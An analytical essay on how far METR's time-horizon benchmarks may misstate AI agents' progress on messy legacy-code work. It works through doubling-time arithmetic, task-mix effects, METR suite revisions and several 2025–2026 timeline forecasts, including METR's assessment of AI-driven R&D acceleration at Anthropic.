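If a benchmark contains too little brownfield work, a forecast based on it may place a milestone a fixed number of months too early. It may also overstate how fast agents are improving, or count a change in the tasks as progress. The data best fit the first error, a fixed delay, because agents have improved at similar rates on METR's cleaner and messier tasks and in several subjects outside software. But almost all of this evidence comes from self-contained tasks that a program can score, so it is weak evidence of how fast agents are improving at the rest of the wholesaler's job.

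### A constant gap

Suppose that an agent's horizon on brownfield work is always its benchmark horizon divided by some number $k$. Both horizons then double equally often, and the brownfield one lags by the time that models need to improve by a factor of $k$:

$$\text{delay} = D \times \log_2 k,$$

where $D$ is the doubling time. The table shows the delay at METR's original doubling time of about seven months and at its latest one, 3.6 months.

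| Gap ($k$) | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months | Delay at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 18 | 4.2 | 15 months | 29 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 24 months | 47 months |

These delays are illustrative because nobody has measured $k$ for brownfield work as a whole. The values 5 and 18 are the ends of the range by which METR's contractors were slower than maintainers, but that range comes from a few small fixes. METR's messiness analysis also found a penalty, though only for moderately messy tasks.

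Even a huge gap causes a fairly modest delay when progress is exponential. If agents could only handle brownfield tasks a hundredth as long as their greenfield ones, they would be only two years behind on the faster trend. That delay matters much more to a company planning next spring's hiring than to someone asking whether agents will do most software work by 2040.

### A widening gap

The delay is much longer if agents also improve more slowly at brownfield work. Take a benchmark horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, and a brownfield horizon of 4 hours that doubles every seven. The time each needs to reach 167 hours, METR's figure for a month of work, is

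$$3.6 \times \log_2 \frac{167}{40} \approx 7 \text{ months}, \qquad 7 \times \log_2 \frac{167}{4} \approx 38 \text{ months}.$$

The lower starting point accounts for about 12 months of the difference and the slower growth for 18. The gap grows from 10 to about 31 after one year and 94 after two.

Only the 40-hour figure has any direct support. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The 4-hour figure and the seven-month brownfield doubling time are assumptions.

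A constant gap and a widening one are hard to tell apart early on. Six months into this example, the widening gap would be about 18 and the constant gap would still be 10. They differ by less than a factor of two, while the error bars on a single METR horizon have typically been about a factor of two in each direction.

The relative gap between newcomers' and maintainers' times could also narrow as jobs get longer. If a newcomer needs a fixed time to learn a codebase, that time is a smaller share of a longer job, and agents would catch up with maintainers faster than the benchmark trend implies.

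### A change in the mix

A trend can also appear when the models haven't changed at all. Suppose that a suite has two kinds of task at every length, and that an agent has a 40-hour horizon on one kind and a 4-hour horizon on the other. If $w$ is the share of tasks of the easier kind, the agent's overall horizon is roughly the length $t$ at which

$$w\,p_{40}(t) + (1 - w)\,p_{4}(t) = 0.5,$$

where $p_{40}$ and $p_4$ are the success rates on METR's curve for those two horizons, with the slope of 0.6 used earlier.

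If 80% of the tasks are the easier kind, the agent's 50% horizon is about 27 hours. At that length it succeeds on 58% of the easier tasks and 16% of the harder ones, which averages 50%. If only 20% are the easier kind, the horizon is about 6 hours, a difference of 2.2 doublings for the same agent. If a benchmark's builders moved from the harder mix to the easier one over a year and compared new scores with old ones, an agent that hadn't improved would seem to double its horizon every five and a half months. The opposite move could hide about eight months of real progress if the horizon were doubling every 3.6 months.

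These numbers are also illustrative, and METR avoids the simplest form of this error by retesting many older models when it changes the suite. But the mix can vary with task length within a single suite. If the one-hour tasks were mostly the harder kind and the 30-hour tasks mostly the easier kind, agents would reach the easier kind as their horizons grew. Going from one hour to 30 hours is 4.9 doublings, and in this example 2.2 of them would come from the mix. This is a realistic worry because benchmark builders who need very long tasks have turned to rebuilding whole programs, and these tasks seem unusually easy for agents given their length.

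### METR's trend estimates

METR's estimates of the doubling time depend on both the task suite and the period. Time Horizon 1.0 is the original suite, and Time Horizon 1.1 is the January 2026 version:

| Suite | Models since 2019 | Models since 2023 | Models since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.0 | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |

The two long-run figures agree partly because METR didn't test the earliest models again, and used their old estimates in both.

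Measured growth since 2023 is faster on the new suite because it lowered the horizons of earlier models (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and raised those of later ones (by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5). Between the original GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon grew about 54-fold on the old suite and 91-fold on the new one. This difference, about three quarters of a doubling, comes mainly from the change in tasks and from chance variation between runs. METR also changed its testing software, but found that this had relatively little effect.

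About a third of the tasks in the updated suite were new, and its estimated doubling time was a fifth shorter. The new estimate lies within the old one's confidence interval, but that offers limited reassurance. METR points out that the interval describes how the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of theirs.

The choice of starting year matters even more. On Time Horizon 1.1, growth since 2024 looks more than twice as fast as growth since 2019. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, finds a similar trend in the older data, with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

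The November 2026 figure of 3.6 months, which Faisal also takes from The Information, is about 110 days. That is about half the original seven months, but it isn't clearly a further acceleration, because it is faster than the Time Horizon 1.1 rate since 2023 but slower than the rate since 2024. Kinniment and colleagues had also changed the tasks again by then.

Revisions like these can move a forecast more than a large brownfield gap would. In January 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa described the long-run growth rate and the date when the horizon reaches 167 hours as the most important results of the original work. Extending the long-run trend put that date in 2030. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months puts it in mid-2027, about three years earlier. At that rate, a constant tenfold gap would delay the date by only one year.

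Forecasts based on the newest models can also overshoot. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon of any model at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and in March Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. A horizon of one work week in November is close to the top of the January range and well below the March figure. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than twelvefold range, which is wider than the tenfold gap in the examples above.

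### Few tasks at the long end

The recent part of the trend depends on a small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the LessWrong user shash42, notes that the best models' horizons were between one and four hours during 2025, a range with only 14 tasks. Many of the candidate tasks in that range were cybersecurity contests or machine learning jobs, areas where AI companies were already working to improve their models. A company could therefore raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

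The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 shows how much one kind of task can matter. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the model's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, whose problems involve optimizing machine learning systems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate. If they are, Opus 4.6 was very good at optimization, and its overall horizon was long partly because optimization problems are common among the suite's longest tasks.

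Most of the human times for the longest tasks are also estimates. When METR enlarged the suite, the number of tasks with measured human times of eight hours or more fell from six to five. In METR's March 2026 analysis, 80% of staff estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than they appear, because the highest of many noisy estimates tend to be too high. METR's attempt to correct for this lowered the best models' horizons by about 30%, but anything from no change to a 60% reduction was plausible.

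A 30% reduction is about half a doubling. The horizon doubled 7.6 times between GPT-4 (3.6 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours), so losing half a doubling would lengthen the doubling time by only about 7%. But it doubled only 2.6 times between OpenAI's o3 (two hours on the same suite) and Opus 4.6, so the same correction would lengthen the doubling time by about 25%. Errors in the long tasks therefore matter most for forecasts based on the last year or so. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the related warning that such errors could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

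The shape of the curve has a similar effect. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, which it had not actually done. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. METR also found that using other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

### Statistical checks on the trend

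The shash42 post also suggests that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the curve that METR fits. The post reproduces the trend using only a model's overall accuracy, the distribution of task lengths and a constant slope, without data on which tasks the model solved.

A METR employee replied in the comments that very different curves also give an exponential trend. The employee attributed this to the tasks being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and models' raw scores on them rising at a steady rate. From one second to 30 hours is about 17 doublings, so if the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would add about 6 percentage points to the overall score. Another commenter puts o3's score at 66% and Opus 4.5's at 75%. That nine-point gain would correspond to one and a half doublings of the horizon, or a 2.8-fold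 increase, which is close to the roughly threefold increase that METR reported.

The trend shows how fast scores rise on these tasks. Time horizons on brownfield tasks would double at the same rate only if scores on a similarly spread set of those tasks rose by as many points a year.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, which better predicted results on tasks outside the fitting data. The curve was flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where models gained horizon with little improvement in ability. This flat stretch may reflect a change in the kinds of task at those lengths, since METR says that the task types common at a given length have a lot of influence.

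The flat stretch has little effect on METR's overall trend. The spline changed horizons most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes and hardly altered the fit for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on the suite without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these ability scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's chart may therefore track ability on the suite quite well even where human time predicts difficulty poorly.

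Forecasts extrapolate beyond the measured range, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should keep the same relationship between human time and difficulty. If the curve of difficulty against human time had another flat stretch between 40 and 167 hours, the one-month milestone would come sooner. A steep stretch there would delay it. Brownfield tasks could have a different curve, with flat and steep stretches in different places.

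ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis also found the doubling time far more robust than the horizons. Allowing for uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. This difference is expected because an error that makes every human time too long by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor but leaves the doubling time unchanged. A constant brownfield gap would also leave it unchanged.

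An error that grows with task length would change the estimated growth rate. If METR's stronger workers attempted the harder tasks, a possibility that ErnestScribbler could not test, METR would have underestimated how long the long tasks take, and real growth would be faster than its estimate. But METR also suspects that it overestimated some of its longest tasks, which would have the opposite effect, so the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

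### Horizons in other domains

When METR applied its method outside software, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software. For visual computer use, such as finding and clicking the right button on a screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

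This is the best evidence that large gaps in level can exist without large gaps in growth rate. If the same were true of brownfield work, a 40- to 100-fold gap would mean a delay of 19 to 24 months on the trend that doubles every 3.6 months. But computer use is a different kind of work, and Kwa gives poor perception as one reason for the gap there. Better vision models may fix that problem without helping an agent that doesn't know about a customer's negotiated exception.

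In some kinds of work, human time may not predict success at all. Kwa cites SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a reasonable stand-in for an engineer's hours, and Kwa doesn't know why there is no correlation. Price may be a poor measure of hours, since a client may pay more for an urgent job. Agents may also fail ordinary software jobs for reasons that have little to do with length.

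The second explanation would be a problem for any forecast based on horizons. On METR's curve, adding 0.41 to an agent's log-odds of success at every task length, enough to raise a 40% success rate to 50%, lengthens the horizon by $0.41/b$ doublings, where $b$ is the slope. That is a 1.6-fold increase if the slope is 0.6, but a 17-fold increase if it is 0.1. If the slope is zero, no particular length separates what the agent can do from what it can't, and the gap $k$ has no meaning.

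SWE-Lancer is one of several examples. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between how long a video-understanding task takes a human and whether a model succeeds at it, and that a separate 2026 study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks also found length a poor predictor of success. Human time predicts success well on METR's software suite, but a forecaster can't assume that it does equally well across all of a company's software work.

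### Evidence for a widening gap

Company records offer some support for the view that task horizons grow more slowly on real work. The rough estimate from OpenAI's delegated tasks was a doubling time of about five months, compared with 3.6 months on METR's suite. If both rates were right, the ratio between the two horizons would double about once a year. Naam also argues that the gap is growing. He estimates that the same models' 80% horizons are 33 times as long on METR's scale as on OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as on Google's. But researchers may have changed what they delegated, so these figures could also reflect a changing mix of tasks.

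Growth rates are also likely to differ. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within one or two years. Progress on tasks selected this way will probably be faster than on tasks chosen at random, even if developers try to be fair to both people and models. Kwa also observes that any task a program can grade can serve as a training environment. AI companies can therefore train models on tasks similar to METR's far more easily than on a tax rule that an accountant has to approve.

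Growth on long jobs could also be faster for other reasons. Cotra argues that few jobs are truly a year long, because people divide big projects into pieces and share them out. If agents could do the same, those that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because it might take two months to divide a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole. Old systems may be especially hard to divide, because a change in one part can break another part that the worker wasn't told about.

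### Why a stable slope is not enough

Almost every check on METR's trend uses METR's own tasks. Researchers have fitted different curves, allowed for errors in human completion times and tested random subsets of the tasks, and the doubling time has held up fairly well. These checks show that the growth rate describes progress on the suite well, but they don't measure how fast agents are improving at kinds of work the suite leaves out.

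None of METR's original tasks required an agent to learn something that only a retired colleague knew. Agents' success on such tasks could have doubled every year or not improved since 2023, and the doubling time estimated from the suite would be the same either way. The confidence intervals don't account for these missing tasks either, because METR calculates them by resampling tasks already in the suite.

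Extrapolating to a month or more is also difficult because, as Kwa points out, most months-long work requires collaboration, while all the tasks in the suite at the time were self-contained. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. METR had no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a person, so its data couldn't support one reading over the other.

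To measure the brownfield growth rate directly, researchers would have to give successive models the same jobs in old systems and know how long each job takes a human. Existing studies meet only some of these requirements. PACE-Bench uses old systems but has no human times. OpenAI's records include estimated times, but the set of jobs changes. METR's comparison of cleaner and messier tasks comes closest, but it covers a narrow range of messiness and only models up to early 2025.

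Such a study would need to run for more than three months. In that time, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 1.8-fold and one that doubles every seven months grows 1.3-fold, a difference too small to detect given METR's usual error bars. Over a year, they grow 10-fold and 3.3-fold, which a reasonably large set of tasks could probably distinguish.

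## What forecasters have done about the gap

Most forecasters who extend METR's trend know that its tasks are cleaner than real work and allow for the difference in some way. The model behind *AI 2027* added months to account for large codebases and missing feedback. The AI Futures Project has since turned to estimates of how much AI speeds up real work. Its forecast dates have moved by years, but the reasons it gives for the largest changes concern how much AI accelerates AI research, not how well agents handle existing code.

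### Adding months for each gap

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, made the most explicit allowance for brownfield work. They wanted to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task that a leading AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

Their "benchmarks and gaps" model starts from RE-Bench, the machine learning research problems that METR also uses. An S-shaped curve fitted to the best scores put saturation sometime in 2026. But RE-Bench requires little background knowledge and no familiarity with a large codebase, so an agent could saturate it and still be far from a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic listed what such an agent would lack and estimated how long each gap would take to cross, in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate. Two professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch did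 the same. These are their median estimates:

| What the agent must learn to handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks in small codebases, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague descriptions and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several codebases that work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The actual projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
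| Much lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Large codebases, vague descriptions and connected codebases come closest to the wholesaler's job. Together they add about 10 months for Lifland, 7 for Jurkovic and 31 for FutureSearch. The delay formula can turn these months into a gap between two horizons. With the doubling time of 4.5 months that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed, the gaps are

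$$2^{10.4/4.5} \approx 5, \qquad 2^{7.2/4.5} \approx 3, \qquad 2^{31.3/4.5} \approx 120.$$

The forecasters agreed that a gap existed, but their estimates of its size differed about 40-fold. They had little evidence. Lifland and Jurkovic based the estimate for large codebases on trends in METR's own suite. For missing feedback, they looked at how much worse agents did on RE-Bench when they couldn't make several attempts and keep the best. Neither comparison involves a large, old system. Lifland's 80% interval for the feedback gap ran from 0.8 to 45 months.

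Lifland and FutureSearch expected vague descriptions and missing tests to be a bigger obstacle than large codebases. Later results from FeatureBench and PACE-Bench suggest the same.

### How the trend's shape changes the cost of a gap

A second model in the same forecast extends METR's trend, and Lifland allowed for the gap by requiring a longer horizon. He judged that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, timed by the best engineers. He raised this 20-fold, to ten years, for METR's tasks, timed by METR's workers.

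The delay from that factor of 20 depends on whether every doubling takes equally long. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to each taking 10% more. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one takes $r$ times as long as the last, then $n$ doublings take

$$4.5 \times \frac{r^n - 1}{r - 1} \text{ months}.$$

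The table applies this to the 15-minute 80% horizon from which the forecast started, counting a working year as 2,000 hours and leaving out the model's other adjustments:

| Each doubling takes | Months to a six-month horizon | Months to a ten-year horizon | Delay from the factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 32 | 37 | 5 months |
| The same time | 54 | 73 | 19 months |
| 10% more time | 96 | 168 | 72 months |

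The same gap causes a delay of five months if the trend is accelerating and six years if it is slowing, so a forecaster could measure the brownfield gap perfectly and still not know how long the delay would be.

The AI Futures Project's later model has a similar parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, pointed out that changing it can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that little data exists on its value. Kwa thinks the argument for acceleration is good. A fully general AI could presumably handle tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and a horizon can reach infinity only if it eventually grows faster than exponentially. But this argument doesn't establish when the acceleration should begin.

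### From task length to speedup

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced both methods. It forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model did, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Its main coding milestone was the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model used METR's horizons to set how capable an AI would have to be to reach that milestone, so it included any brownfield gap in the required horizon instead of adding a separate number of months.

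By August 2026, the forecasters were dissatisfied with this approach. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other methods. One is based on AI companies' revenue. The other, their favourite, is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies.

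Uplift makes a separate allowance for brownfield work less necessary, because engineers experience it on their actual jobs, with old code, missing tests and reviewers. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, which gives

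$$5 \times \log_2 \frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1} \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

or May 2028. The weakness is that nobody knows the current uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's second developer trial, as roughly a lower bound, and that value would move the date to 2030. An Anthropic staff survey averaged 4, which would move it to September 2027. Given how badly the developers in METR's first trial judged their own speed, surveys are a shaky basis for choosing between these dates.

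All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the agreement is limited reassurance because the same people chose the inputs.

The forecasts then moved sharply in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said they all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. At that milestone, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The table also includes an April revision from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026):

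| Forecast made | Milestone | Median or most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030, FutureSearch 2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 for all the forecasters |

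The most influential new evidence in November was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. In August, even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Several of their new methods extend the trend in research speedup or in the share of work that AI automates, and don't use task length.

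The record so far doesn't show whether the original additions for brownfield work were right. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%. By August, their estimate was 70% to 90%. If METR's assessment is correct, however, AI's effect on research is now five months ahead of the scenario. Both comparisons cover overall progress, and nobody has tested when agents crossed the individual gaps.

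### A forecast that was too low

Ajeya Cotra's experience in early 2026 is a good argument against lowering a forecast too far to account for the gap between benchmarks and real work. In January, Cotra forecast that agents would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added an allowance for faster recent growth. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 made the forecast look too low. The suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once, though only four reliably. With ten months left, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

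Cotra's new guess of a time horizon of more than 100 hours was for tasks like those in METR's suite, which Cotra describes as not very precisely specified. On extremely well-specified tasks, such as writing a C compiler, agents already seemed to have horizons of more than 100 hours. If so, their horizons were at least eight times as long on these tasks as on METR's.

This suggests that agents can do more with a complete specification than METR's suite shows. It also supports part of the worry about bias, because METR's tasks are far better specified than many requests at work. If a fuller specification lengthens the horizon eightfold, a vaguer one could plausibly shorten it by a similar factor. Cotra's January forecast underestimated progress on the benchmark itself, so the error is not evidence that the gap is small.

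### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam argues that the gap is very large and growing. His strongest evidence is the low success rates reported by OpenAI and Google, which have little reason to make their own agents look bad. Those rates also come from work that people needed done rather than from another set of test tasks.

Naam matches the horizons in two ways. Comparing the same models on both scales gives ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Using the best horizon of any model on September 1 instead gives 133 and 177, but the extra factor of about four has nothing to do with the difference between benchmark tasks and real work. The ratios of 111 and 114 for the *AI 2027* scenario test that scenario rather than METR's measurements.

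The longer horizons in these ratios are also estimates, which Naam derives from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, his September 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 130 hours. That is about eight times the longest horizon METR considered reliable on its suite at the time, and more than three times its November figure of about 40 hours.

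The same-model ratios are more reliable. A 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. But the two scales define success differently, because OpenAI counts an agent as failing if it needs one quick decision from a researcher.

The gap is 40-fold at the 80% horizon but 18-fold at the 50% horizon, which the earlier calculation from OpenAI's figures put at roughly 2.2 hours. If the gap stayed constant, the delay at METR's latest doubling time would be 19 months at the 80% level and 15 months at the 50% level. Naam's conclusion that the gap is widening is also based on the 80% horizon. At OpenAI, that horizon barely grew between March and October, while the 50% horizon more than doubled.

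Naam responds to three objections: that the Epoch index might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead, and that some tasks might be impossible. A lead for Anthropic can't explain a gap between two measurements of OpenAI's models. Impossible tasks could explain a substantial part of it. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks as given, an agent would need to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, the impossible tasks alone would shorten the 80% horizon about fivefold and the 50% horizon only 1.5-fold. That would reduce a 33-fold gap to a nearly sevenfold one.

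### Why ten-minute jobs aren't automated

Soon after METR published its original paper, Epoch AI published an essay on why people still wrote their own emails if AI could do most one-hour tasks. Only one of the essay's three reasons involves anything like brownfield work.

Time horizons differ enormously between kinds of task. A similar analysis based on chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes, the best systems scored just over 40% when the essay was written, compared with 73% for people. The essay predicted that AI would come close to solving that benchmark within the year, so a large gap in one domain need not last.

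Reliability is another reason, because many jobs need a success rate far above 50%. Epoch's rough calculation divides the 50% horizon by 100 to get the 99% horizon, which reduced the one-hour horizon of 2025 to less than a minute. It reduces a 40-hour horizon to 24 minutes, so by that estimate reliability alone no longer explains why people do so many ten-minute jobs themselves. However, the calculation extrapolates METR's curve far beyond its data. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, with almost no errors in the tasks.

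The remaining reason is that the AI lacks context. It can write a fluent reply to a job offer but doesn't know whether the recipient wants the job or what was said in an earlier conversation. The task is easy, but the AI is missing information it needs, much as it would be when making a small change to the wholesaler's system. Epoch concludes that METR's doubling time deserves more attention than the current horizon. This is sensible if the missing context lowers the horizon by a constant factor, but the essay has no data on whether it does.

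### Forecasts about AI research

A defender of these forecasts could reply that they concern AI research, so it doesn't matter how well agents would handle a wholesaler's old invoicing system. On this view, if agents speed up work at the companies that build them, those companies will build better agents, which can deal with such systems later.

The best support for this reply is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of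 the current acceleration.

Anthropic's engineers presumably do much of their work in existing private code, with reviewers and restricted permissions. If AI has caused most of a doubling in the company's progress, agents are very useful there despite those obstacles. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' labour to double progress. Computing power also contributes to progress, so researchers would have to discover software improvements two to three times as fast. If their labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to those discoveries, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because new ideas become harder to find.

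Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12. But in July, Kwa (2026) inferred only that AI had more than doubled researchers' output, based on an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merged per day. Others at METR disagree with the analysis. Both calculations depend on economic assumptions that nobody has tested at such speeds.

The assessment is much weaker evidence that benchmark bias doesn't matter, because its main measure of progress is itself a set of benchmarks. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and found growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If AI companies are getting better mainly at improving models on tasks that a program can check, this measure would show an acceleration that might not extend to other kinds of work. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the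 findings apply to more complex real-world work.

The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replots the data and finds that they fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

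Some AI research also differs from METR's suite. Lifland and Jurkovic included large codebases and vague instructions in their list because AI companies have them. The tasks that METR added in November to represent research judgment are relevant to automating AI research, and models did worse on them. The reply therefore defends a forecast that AI will speed up research better than one that AI will replace researchers, and it doesn't defend a forecast about software jobs in general.

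If the acceleration is real, though, it shortens the delay from any gap that AI progress can close. Lifland's 10 months for brownfield features, measured at the 2024 pace, would shrink to about six months at 1.7 times that pace.

### Replacing old systems

Agents might also avoid the difficulties of an old system by replacing it. MirrorCode shows that they can sometimes rebuild a program from its behaviour alone, and Cotra cites an agent's port of a very large game. Because the old program serves as a precise specification, replacing it turns a vague brownfield job into the kind of task agents have done best.

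An agent could first build the wholesaler a new invoicing system that calculates tax in one place, then add the new rule there. The ten-line change might then be easy, and the cost of the rewrite matters less as agents become cheaper. A measured brownfield penalty could therefore be a poor guide to what companies eventually do.

But the old system shows only what it does, not which of its behaviours people still need. The agent would have to reproduce the customer's negotiated exception without knowing whether the agreement is still in force. It might also lose rules that still matter. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in the Visual Basic study, and its errors would have reached live purchase approvals if nobody had checked.

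A rewrite also adds a lot of organizational work. Someone has to move the data, connect the accountants' import, run both systems side by side for a while and take responsibility for the switch. This could take longer than the ten-line change the wholesaler wanted. The argument for replacement is stronger for self-contained programs whose outputs are easy to record than for systems that a whole company depends on.

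### Reorganizing work around agents

Companies can also adapt the work to agents, for example by documenting unwritten knowledge and adding tests, instead of waiting for more capable agents. Cotra notes that agents are cheaper and much more patient than people, so they could do far more documentation and tracking than human teams have. An agent that interviewed the wholesaler's staff and wrote a test for every exception would narrow the gap for later agents.

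In Epoch's email example, people might have to record their in-person conversations to give an AI the context for every reply. This would raise privacy and security problems and require new social norms. Epoch points out that automation has historically required a lot of reorganization for similar reasons.

So far, human review seems to offset much of the benefit of using agents, as in an October study summarized in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Better agents won't necessarily reduce that work in proportion. Kwa warns that an agent with twice the horizon may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer.

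When models improve faster, a fixed gap in their time horizon adds fewer months to a forecast, but a company may still need two years to reorganize its procedures.
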